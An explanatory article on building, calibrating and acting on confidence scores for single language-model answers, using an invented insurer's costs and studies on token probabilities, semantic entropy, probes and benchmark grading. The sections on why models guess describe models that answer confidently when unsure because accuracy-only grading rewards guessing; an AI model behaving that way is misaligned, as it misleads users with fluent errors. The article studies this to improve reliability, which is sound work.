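# Confidence scores for individual language-model answers: how to build, calibrate and act on them

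## What a confidence score on a single answer is

A confidence score is a number that a developer attaches to one answer from a large language model to indicate how likely that answer is to be correct. A large language model is a program that writes a reply piece by piece, following statistical patterns in the text it was trained on. Some replies are wrong, and a wrong reply often looks just like a right one. Anyone using a model for customer letters or loan applications therefore has to decide which replies can be used without human review. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe the score as a gate, where the system acts on answers that score above a chosen value and sends the rest to a person. Without a gate, the operator has to either let every error through or pay someone to read every answer.

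*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) notes that definitions of "confidence" and "uncertainty" vary and that some works use the two words interchangeably. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates them more clearly. It uses "uncertainty" for how widely the possible replies to a question spread, and "confidence" for a property of one particular reply. A model can spread its replies widely and still give one of them a high confidence score.

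### From tokens to an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step, the network takes the question and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again, until it picks an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

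*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length 1. The line is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the piece the dart hits is the next token. Developers can remove the tiny pieces before the throw, or use a setting called temperature to exaggerate or even out the differences in length. They can also skip the dart and always take the longest piece.

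Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability that the model writes exactly this string:

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This product measures how typical the answer is of the network's training data, not the chance that the answer is right, although Liu and colleagues call it the "confidence score" of a generated text. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the text in its training data, and, as Aboulalaâ points out, no term in the training objective refers to the world. A popular misconception can therefore get a high score.

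A second problem is that different wordings of the same answer split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) observed that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they are the same answer. Suppose a model, asked whether a policy covers a burst pipe, puts 0.5 on "Yes", 0.3 on "Yes, it does" and 0.2 on "No". The string "Yes" gets 0.5, although its meaning has a total probability of 0.8. Length also distorts the product of the token probabilities. An answer of twenty tokens at 0.95 each scores 0.36, while a one-token answer at 0.95 scores 0.95, though the two may be equally reliable. Averaging over the tokens removes most of the length effect, but the average is not the probability of any event.

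Developers also train models further to give good answers rather than merely likely text, which changes the probabilities again. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that aims for accuracy should predict heads every time, so its probability of writing "heads" should be near 1, while its chance of being right stays at 0.6. They argue that much of what researchers report as overconfidence in such models is a category error, because there was no reason to expect the two numbers to match. They seem right about what the model's probability means, but it could still help tell good answers from bad ones.

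Step-by-step reasoning widens the gap. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su et al., 2025) tested a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on multiple-choice science questions with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 88%. It also cut the entropy of the model's choice, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the options, by more than 90%, and the remaining wrong answers received high probabilities too. This is plausibly because the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes the final letter, so that letter's probability mostly reflects agreement with the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

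All of this supports Alves and Vermeersch's statement that no quantity produced during generation gives the probability that the whole answer is correct. Someone has to estimate that probability afterwards by comparing answers with outcomes.

### What "correct" has to mean first

Comparing answers with outcomes requires a rule that takes a question and an answer and returns a verdict on whether the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues call this rule a correctness function and warn that the choice of rule profoundly affects the results.

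The simplest rule compares the answer with a reference answer. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions with a passage for each, Alves and Vermeersch counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or reached 0.8 on a standard measure of word overlap. Such rules can mislabel many answers. When Cheng and colleagues graded one model's answers to one set of questions in two ways, 37% were correct by text matching and 77% by meaning. A score fitted to the text-matching labels would estimate the chance that an answer matches the text, but a customer wants to know whether it is correct. Checking a sample by hand reveals such errors early. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had people re-grade 200 outputs and found that the automatic graders agreed on 195. In all five disagreements, the grader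 had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting.

An expert's verdict suits questions that have no single reference answer, but it is slow and expensive to get, and experts disagree. A third option is to count an answer as correct if a document, such as the policy wording, supports it. That is easier to check, but an answer can be fully supported by a document that is out of date.

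The verdict also has to be about the specific answer being scored. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether one response is correct from the model's capability on the question, which is how often the model would get that question right over many attempts. If seven attempts in ten succeed, the capability is 0.7. Each individual answer is still either right or wrong, and further evidence about that answer can move its score well away from 0.7.

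### Tone, raw score, probability and trust

People often treat four different things as one. The first is a fluent tone, which is a matter of style. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that flawed responses are hard to detect because they often read as fluent and realistic. Hedging is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In an example that Wagner and Abend discuss, one reply states a man's date of birth outright and another hedges the same date with "I think" and "not sure". Since the date is the same, either both replies are right or both are wrong.

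A raw score is any confidence number that has not yet been compared with outcomes, such as the product of the token probabilities, a "90%" that the model writes after its answer, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. It usually lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability. It becomes a calibrated probability only when labelled answers (those already marked right or wrong) show that each value matches how often answers with that score are correct.

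Trust describes how the reader treats an answer. A claims handler who sends a letter without checking anything in it trusts it, whatever its confidence score. A *trust score*, however, is a confidence score that also uses evidence from outside the model, such as a check against documents.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely scores match the frequency of correct answers. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well scores separate correct from incorrect answers. The usual measure is *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an ROC-AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

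If ten answers, seven correct and three incorrect, all get a score of 0.7, the calibration is perfect, because 70% of the answers with that score are correct. But the score doesn't help find the three errors, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) both use a constant score like this to show that calibration alone is not enough.

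If the same seven correct answers instead score 0.98 and the three incorrect ones score 0.90, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. The ROC-AUC is therefore 1, and a threshold of 0.95 removes all the errors. But the score is a very poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, because none of the three answers at 0.90 is correct.

The second fault is much easier to fix. *Recalibration* fits a function on labelled answers that maps raw scores to observed frequencies of correctness, and here it would map 0.98 to 1 and 0.90 to 0. No function can make the constant score distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because equal inputs give equal outputs.

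Real scores can also look well calibrated but rank answers poorly. Alves and Vermeersch had a small model state its confidence along with each answer. Those scores had an *expected calibration error* (ECE, the average gap between score and observed accuracy over groups of answers with similar scores) of 0.07, which looks respectable, but a ROC-AUC of 0.57, which is close to guessing. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22 and a ROC-AUC of 0.88. A developer who compared the two on ECE alone would have chosen the stated confidence, even though the classifier was much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Recalibration then lowered the classifier's ECE to 0.006 without changing its ranking.

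Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in other small models. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of a score based on agreement among ten sampled answers, but also about half the *resolution*, the part of the *Brier score* that measures discrimination. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. No model in either study had more than about 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems, although the reasoning behind the trap applies to models of any size.

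Calibration also holds only for the set of questions used to measure it. Matta and colleagues illustrate this by keeping only the answers that a model gets wrong, where any score above zero is too high. This test is slightly unfair, because nobody can select those answers in advance. However, a developer can often recognise the kind of question before the model replies. *Group calibration* means that the scores match how often answers are correct within each named kind of question or user, as well as over all answers.

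### What a developer can see

The choice of score depends on how much of the model a developer can inspect. A developer who has the model's weights can read its *internal states*, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token. A company that rents a model over the internet normally cannot read these, though the service may return *token probabilities* with the text. Some services return *text only*. Someone with the weights can also use the token probabilities and the text.

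Surveys often reduce this to two classes, "white-box" and "black-box" (or "open-box" and "closed-box"), but the labels can mislead. Abbasli and colleagues classify SPUQ, a method that varies the prompt and looks at how the replies change, as open-box, while Liu and colleagues classify it as black-box. It is safer to check exactly which numbers a method uses.

More access to the model helps, but unevenly. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiments, the classifier on internal states reached a ROC-AUC of 0.88, while the average token probability of the answer reached 0.80. Separate classifiers that saw only the text of the passage, question and answer also reached 0.80, after training on tens of thousands of labelled answers. These results come from one model with 2 billion parameters, and over 98% of the test questions came from SQuAD, where the answer appears in the passage. Even with text-only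 access, one can estimate confidence by using labelled data or calling the model repeatedly.

### An insurer with 1,000 questions a day

In this invented example, an insurer's assistant answers 1,000 customer questions a day. Most are routine, such as how to report a broken windscreen. A few are unusual, such as one about a burst pipe in a house that has stood empty since spring and is half let to a lodger.

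| Kind of question | Answers a day | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Unusual | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A claims handler's review costs 5 euros. An uncaught error costs 40 euros, so sending every answer out unread costs 4,000 euros a day. The 90% in the bottom row is the *aggregate accuracy*, the share of all answers in a test set or a period that are correct. Scoring every answer 0.90 would match the aggregate accuracy exactly but fail group calibration, because the score would be 5 points too low for routine questions and 45 points too high for unusual ones.

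The *prior* is the probability that an answer is correct before anyone considers the evidence specific to that answer. It depends on the kind of question, and is 0.95 for a routine question and 0.45 for an unusual one. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing it with a correct answer divided by the probability of seeing it with an incorrect one. Updating the prior with the evidence gives the *posterior*. The insurer also needs a *threshold*, the score below which an answer must be reviewed before it goes out. *Coverage* is the share of answers that go out unreviewed because they pass the threshold, and *escalation* means sending an answer, or the decision it concerns, to a person.

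The developer first decides whether a score is worth having, given what errors and reviews cost. If it is, the developer chooses from the signals that the available access permits, sets a prior for each kind of question, and recalibrates and tests the score on labelled answers. It makes sense to set a threshold and plan what reviewers will see and do only after these steps. The questions, documents and model all change after launch, so someone has to keep checking the scores against outcomes.

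## Why average accuracy does not tell you which answers to trust

The insurer's assistant is right 90% of the time, which is enough to compare the costs of two ways of handling its answers. Sending every answer out unread costs 4,000 euros a day. Having claims handlers review all 1,000 answers at 5 euros each costs 5,000, and that generously assumes they catch every error, so sending everything out is cheaper. Reviewing a random sample doesn't help, because a random answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it saves 4 euros on average and costs 5.

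A third policy also considers the kind of question. The handlers review only the answers to the 100 unusual questions, which costs 500 euros, and the 45 errors in the routine answers cost another 1,800, for a total of 2,300 euros. Each review costs 5 euros. It saves an average of 22 euros on an unusual question, because 55% of those answers are wrong, but only 2 euros on a routine one. This policy costs 1,700 euros a day less than the cheaper of the other two. The model is 90% accurate under all three, so the saving comes entirely from knowing where the errors are. Real errors can cluster too. In a clinical study described in the section on setting the prior, they fall in a few types of case.

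Sorting by kind is still crude, because the handlers read 45 unusual answers that were fine and 45 wrong routine answers reach customers. A perfect score would pick out only the 100 wrong answers, so reviewing them would cost 500 euros and no wrong answer would reach a customer. No real score will be perfect, so scoring individual answers could save at most 1,800 euros more, the difference between 2,300 and 500 euros.

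### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose a hard winter brings more burst pipes, and unusual questions rise from 100 to 300 in every 1,000. The assistant now gets 665 of 700 routine questions right and 135 of 300 unusual ones, or 800 in total. Its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, although the model has not changed. A manager who watches only the average would probably conclude that the model had got worse.

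| Policy | Cost with 100 unusual questions | Cost with 300 unusual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Send every answer out unread | 4,000 euros | 8,000 euros |
| Review every answer | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Review only the unusual ones | 2,300 euros | 2,900 euros |

Reviewing everything is now cheaper than reviewing nothing. The two policies cost the same at 87.5% accuracy, which the insurer reaches at 150 unusual questions a day. Someone who had settled on sending everything out in the autumn would be losing money by January without any warning from the model. The third policy needs no change, because routine answers are still right 95% of the time and unusual ones 45%. (A hard winter might also make the unusual questions harder, and then those two figures would need measuring again.)

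Accuracy figures from elsewhere have the same weakness. This assistant would score 92.5% on a test set with 5% unusual questions and 70% on one with half unusual questions, and a vendor could honestly publish either number.

### Agents became more accurate faster than they became predictable

An agent is a system that lets a language model act through tools, such as a web browser or a booking database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a single success rate tells users too little about agents, and they borrow a fuller description from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four dimensions, with twelve metrics between them:

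- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instruction.
- Predictability: how good its stated confidence is, in both calibration and discrimination.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both are 50% accurate, but a user can plan around failures only if they keep happening on the same tasks.

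They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its own confidence when it finished.

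Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose much faster. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, so their stated confidence is closer to their success rate. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. GAIA probably deserves more weight here, since an agent that solves 80% of the 26 τ-bench tasks leaves only about five failures to detect. The study used only what the agents reported about themselves, so another signal might have done better.

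The study's combined predictability score, which is 1 minus the Brier score, can hide this problem because higher accuracy alone can raise the score. An agent that is right half the time and always states a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75. One that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9 scores 0.91, although neither agent's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

Faulty answer keys can make calibration look worse than it is, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its correct answer is marked wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compared the 26 sound tasks with the full τ-bench and found that predictability was better on the sound tasks for almost every agent.

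### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how confident errors, called hallucinations, arise and why they persist.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper proves that producing only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly, the model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. For an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday that the text never mentions, there is no pattern to learn, so misclassification is unavoidable. In a simplified setting, the error rate after this first stage should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get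 at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong, so an average over capitals and birthdays would understate accuracy on capitals and overstate it on birthdays.

The proof covers only the first stage of training. Later training could teach a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about obscure birthdays, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are usually graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right once in 365 times. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess. Letting the model search the web doesn't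 remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

They looked at ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticized four older benchmarks for the same reason: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

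*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, uses the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA to illustrate the problem. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with each answer graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*).

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
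| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Across all questions, o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but only 24% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The lower accuracy of gpt-5-thinking-mini does not seem to come from knowing less than o4-mini. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the later version of the paper, tests this by running GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA again, with somewhat different figures. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. When the instructions explained that only correct answers earn credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

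These figures also allow a rough check on whether GPT-5-mini declined the right questions. *I-CALM* (2026) points out that a model can reduce its errors just by refusing more often, and proposes asking for a forced guess after each refusal. An insurance assistant that refused half of its questions at random would halve its errors but lose 450 good answers a day. GPT-5-mini did much better than random refusal. On the plain questions, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. Telling it to guess produced answers to about another 62% of the questions but raised accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. The 43% and 9% figures are approximate and come from separate runs, but the gap between them is large.

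### Grading with a confidence target

The alternative that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a target t between 0 and 1 and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the model's expected score when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer exactly when its chance of being right, p, exceeds the target, t.

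A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for a target of 0.75, which must be a mistake, and the *Nature* version has 3.) At a target of 0, wrong answers lose nothing, so the score is ordinary accuracy. For the insurer, an unreviewed right answer saves a 5-euro review and an unreviewed wrong one loses a net 35 euros, so the penalty is 35/5 = 7 points. The formula derived in the section on thresholds then gives a target of 0.875.

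Subtracting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer in the table above puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both would have done better by never answering, which scores 0, but neither model was told about a penalty.

Other scoring schemes create the same incentive. The *Nature* version mostly gives t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is p − τ. That paper adds the caveat that an incentive to answer only when p is high enough does not ensure that the model can estimate p accurately.

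Several national exams have used penalties for wrong answers, which are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues want two further changes. First, the question should state the penalty, a practice they call an open rubric, because a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. Second, the main benchmarks should adopt this grading, because a few specialised tests will not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

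Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard, in a test of how stated penalties for errors affect scores. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered all four models' scores. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, even though it made fewer errors. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every model's score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. A developer who follows the scores would therefore keep the safeguard only under the stated penalty.

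All four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. This is a good reason to estimate the chance of a correct answer separately instead of relying on the model to decide when to abstain.

### Where such grading is in use

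*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, cites the 2025 paper as a reason for penalising wrong guesses. Its net score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for refusals. This corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the benchmark among its factuality benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues also point to a net score of the same form in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6.

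When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place because it got more questions right, but The Decoder reported that its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, so a high rate means the model usually guesses when it doesn't know.

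Scores have risen a lot since then. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies wrong answers on about 22% of the questions, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, since it is outside the top three on net score. An insurer choosing on accuracy alone would pick Claude Fable 5.1, which guesses most readily of the three.

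It is unclear to what extent better grading will change the models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* separates training, where rewards shape the model directly, from the later choice of which models to release. Reforming a benchmark affects that choice, but it affects training only if developers also train on the benchmark. Another limit, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

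### When the average is enough

When an uncaught error costs less than a review, no confidence score can make reviewing worthwhile, so the operator can do without one. If an error cost the insurer 4 euros instead of 40, sending out every answer unreviewed would cost 400 euros a day. Even with a perfect score that flagged only the 100 wrong answers, reviewing them would cost 500 euros.

Average accuracy may also be enough when a person checks every output. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

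Answers may also be about equally reliable. If a model answered both routine and unusual questions correctly 90% of the time, sorting them by kind would not help. Some decisions depend only on totals. An insurer forecasting next week's complaints needs the number of errors, which it can estimate from average accuracy as long as the mix of questions stays the same.

The most serious objection is that errors may be expensive and unevenly spread while no available signal shows where they are. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models without special training as limited in their ability to show when a person should take over, whether through token probabilities or stated confidence, especially when they reason step by step. If nothing separates right answers from wrong ones, the best available score for every answer is the average accuracy, which can't show which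 answers to review. The insurer would then have only its first two policies to choose from and would send everything out for 4,000 euros.

A developer can test this objection before building anything elaborate by labelling a few hundred answers of each kind as right or wrong. The labels would show whether accuracy differs between kinds, and in the example that difference alone is worth 1,700 euros a day. If accuracy doesn't differ, the developer can still use the same labels to check whether some signal, from the model or elsewhere, separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

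## Choosing a signal: token probabilities, repeated samples, internal states and outside checks

A developer can use the labelled answers to test four families of signal: the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, the network's internal states, and checks against something outside the model, such as a document or a database. They need different access and computing time, and they miss different errors. (The model's own statement of how sure it is has the next section to itself.)

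### Token probabilities

Suppose a customer asks how much the policy pays for a burst pipe, and the assistant replies with a 20-token sentence that gives the amount as 5,000 euros. To keep the sums simple, let the amount be a single token. The network gave it a probability of 0.55 and gave 0.40 to the runner-up, 2,500. The other 19 tokens had a probability of 0.99 each. Three scores are common:

- The mean averages the logarithms of the probabilities (*log-probabilities*, the form in which services usually return them) and converts the result back into a probability. Here it is 0.96.
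- The minimum is the lowest probability of any token, here 0.55.
- The margin is the gap between the chosen token and the runner-up, here 0.15 for the amount.

The mean is high only because 19 predictable tokens outweigh the one that matters. If one of those predictable tokens were instead an unusual opening word, such as "Gladly", with a probability of 0.10, the mean would fall to 0.86 and the minimum to 0.10, although the amount would be just as likely to be right. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) warns that one unusual word can lower a whole answer's score in this way.

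A developer can avoid both problems by scoring only the *answer span*, the tokens that carry the answer itself. The span is easy to find if the model has to put the amount in a separate labelled field. In a multiple-choice question, the span is one letter, and the developer can compare only the available letters. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.2, A's share is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the span has to exclude that reasoning. Even then, the score may not be very informative, as Cheng and colleagues showed in their experiment.

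Long answers often have no short span of tokens that determines whether they are correct. Huang and colleagues work at Capital One, an American bank, where a model drafts answers of several sentences for customer-support staff. The correctness of these answers rarely depends on a few tokens. A score based on token probabilities had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 there, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

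Token probabilities are generated along with the text, so they require almost no extra computation, but some models don't return them. In Goh and Mueller's tests for *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro returned any. They also list Anthropic's models and some other reasoning models from OpenAI and Google as not providing them. This was the position in March 2026, and providers change their interfaces, so a developer should check the documentation for the exact model and mode. Huang and colleagues describe a workaround from earlier research, which is to use a smaller open model's probabilities as a stand-in for those of the closed one.

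Even with a perfectly isolated span, a high probability means only that the amount is likely given the training data and the prompt. If the prompt contains last year's policy wording, the outdated amount will probably score highly.

### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output. The developer asks the same question several times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can differ, and checks how much they agree. Two answers can say the same thing in different words, so software first groups them by meaning, typically by having a model check whether each of two answers implies the other. *Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. The standard reference is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, *Nature*, 2024), which built on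 a version that three of the four had published in 2023.

Suppose the insurer samples ten answers to the burst-pipe question. Seven say that the policy pays up to 5,000 euros, two say 2,500, and one says that it pays nothing. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten answers agreed, H would be 0. If they had ten different meanings, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers would also score 2.30, even if seven of them meant the same. (The full version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gives it. Counting answers, as here, needs only the text.)

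The 0.80 describes the question, so it is the same whichever of the ten answers the customer receives. To score a particular answer, the developer can use the share of samples that agree with it. That share is 0.7 for "5,000 euros" and 0.1 for "nothing", but neither number is a calibrated probability yet.

Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, and grouping them can take up to 45 pairwise comparisons. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested large models on chemistry and materials questions, at about 0.4 US cents per answer. At that price, ten samples for each of the insurer's 1,000 daily questions would cost about 42 dollars a day, while a single review costs 5 euros. Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost, although samples can run in parallel. Huang and colleagues rejected sampling for live customer support because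 it was too slow and expensive.

It is less clear how much the extra samples add when token probabilities are available. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 scores on five models. They removed the least certain answers first and measured how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 matches random removal and 1 matches the best possible order. On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy reached 0.59 and the plain product of the token probabilities reached 0.58. The best score, *semantic density*, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the other likely samples, reached 0.64.

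Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found a bigger advantage for some models. On trivia questions with one right answer, semantic entropy beat a score based on sentence probability by 0 to 0.13 on a measure interpreted like ROC-AUC. Neither result would surprise me, but a developer who already has token probabilities should check that sampling improves on them before adopting it.

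### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten samples give 2,500 euros and the right amount is 5,000, the semantic entropy is 0 and the answer looks certain. This is the central objection to the field in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), which argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, not whether they are true. The logic is hard to dispute, but it takes experiments to find out how often a model repeats the same error across samples.

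A simple agreement check caught 86% of the wrong formulas for rare chemical compounds in a study by Polat and colleagues, who had expected all eight samples to agree on the same wrong formula. On average, the most common formula made up only 21% of the samples. The training data may contain too little about an obscure compound to favour any one formula, so each attempt produces a different one. But a popular misconception or an outdated document in the prompt pushes every sample towards the same wrong answer. The document is the bigger concern for the insurer, because all ten samples are generated from the same policy wording.

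The agreement checks also raised many false alarms. Semantic entropy flagged 93% of the wrong molecular formulas, but only 31% of the formulas it flagged were wrong. About 22% of all the formulas were wrong, so it must have flagged roughly two thirds of the full set.

Numerical answers were even harder. For formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the sampled values varied whether or not the model's main answer was right. A simple agreement check flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. Across the models, 36% of that check's flags were justified, compared with 51% for semantic entropy, which groups nearly equal values. An insurer that samples repair estimates would likewise first have to decide whether 1,950 and 2,000 euros count as the same answer.

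### Reading correctness from internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from a network's internal states whether an answer is correct. Huang and colleagues built one for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in these steps:

1. Support staff rate the assistant's answers as they use them, and experts then check a sample of the answers for correctness and completeness. This gives the labels.
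2. The developer runs the model again over the instructions, question, retrieved passages and finished answer.
3. At one of the network's 32 layers, software records the internal state for each token of the answer and discards the rest.
4. A small network reads these states in order and returns a score between 0 and 1.

Training rewards the probe for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones and penalises any gap between its average confidence and its average accuracy over a batch of examples. The ROC-AUC was 0.77 with that penalty and 0.74 without it. Huang and colleagues argue that internal states carry more information than token probabilities, because the last step of the network compresses those states into a choice among vocabulary entries.

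Before any filtering, 90% of the bank's answers were right, the same as the insurer's. With a threshold of 0.5, the system withheld 29.9% of answers, and 95% of the rest were right. At those rates, the insurer would send 299 of its 1,000 answers to claims handlers and let 35 errors through, at a cost of about 2,900 euros a day. Sending everything out unread would cost 4,000 euros, and reviewing every unusual question would cost 2,300 euros. A version that used layer 16 instead of layer 32 withheld 31.3% of answers, and 97% of the rest were right, which would cost the insurer about 2,400 euros. A sophisticated signal can therefore do worse than sorting questions by kind, though the insurer could use both.

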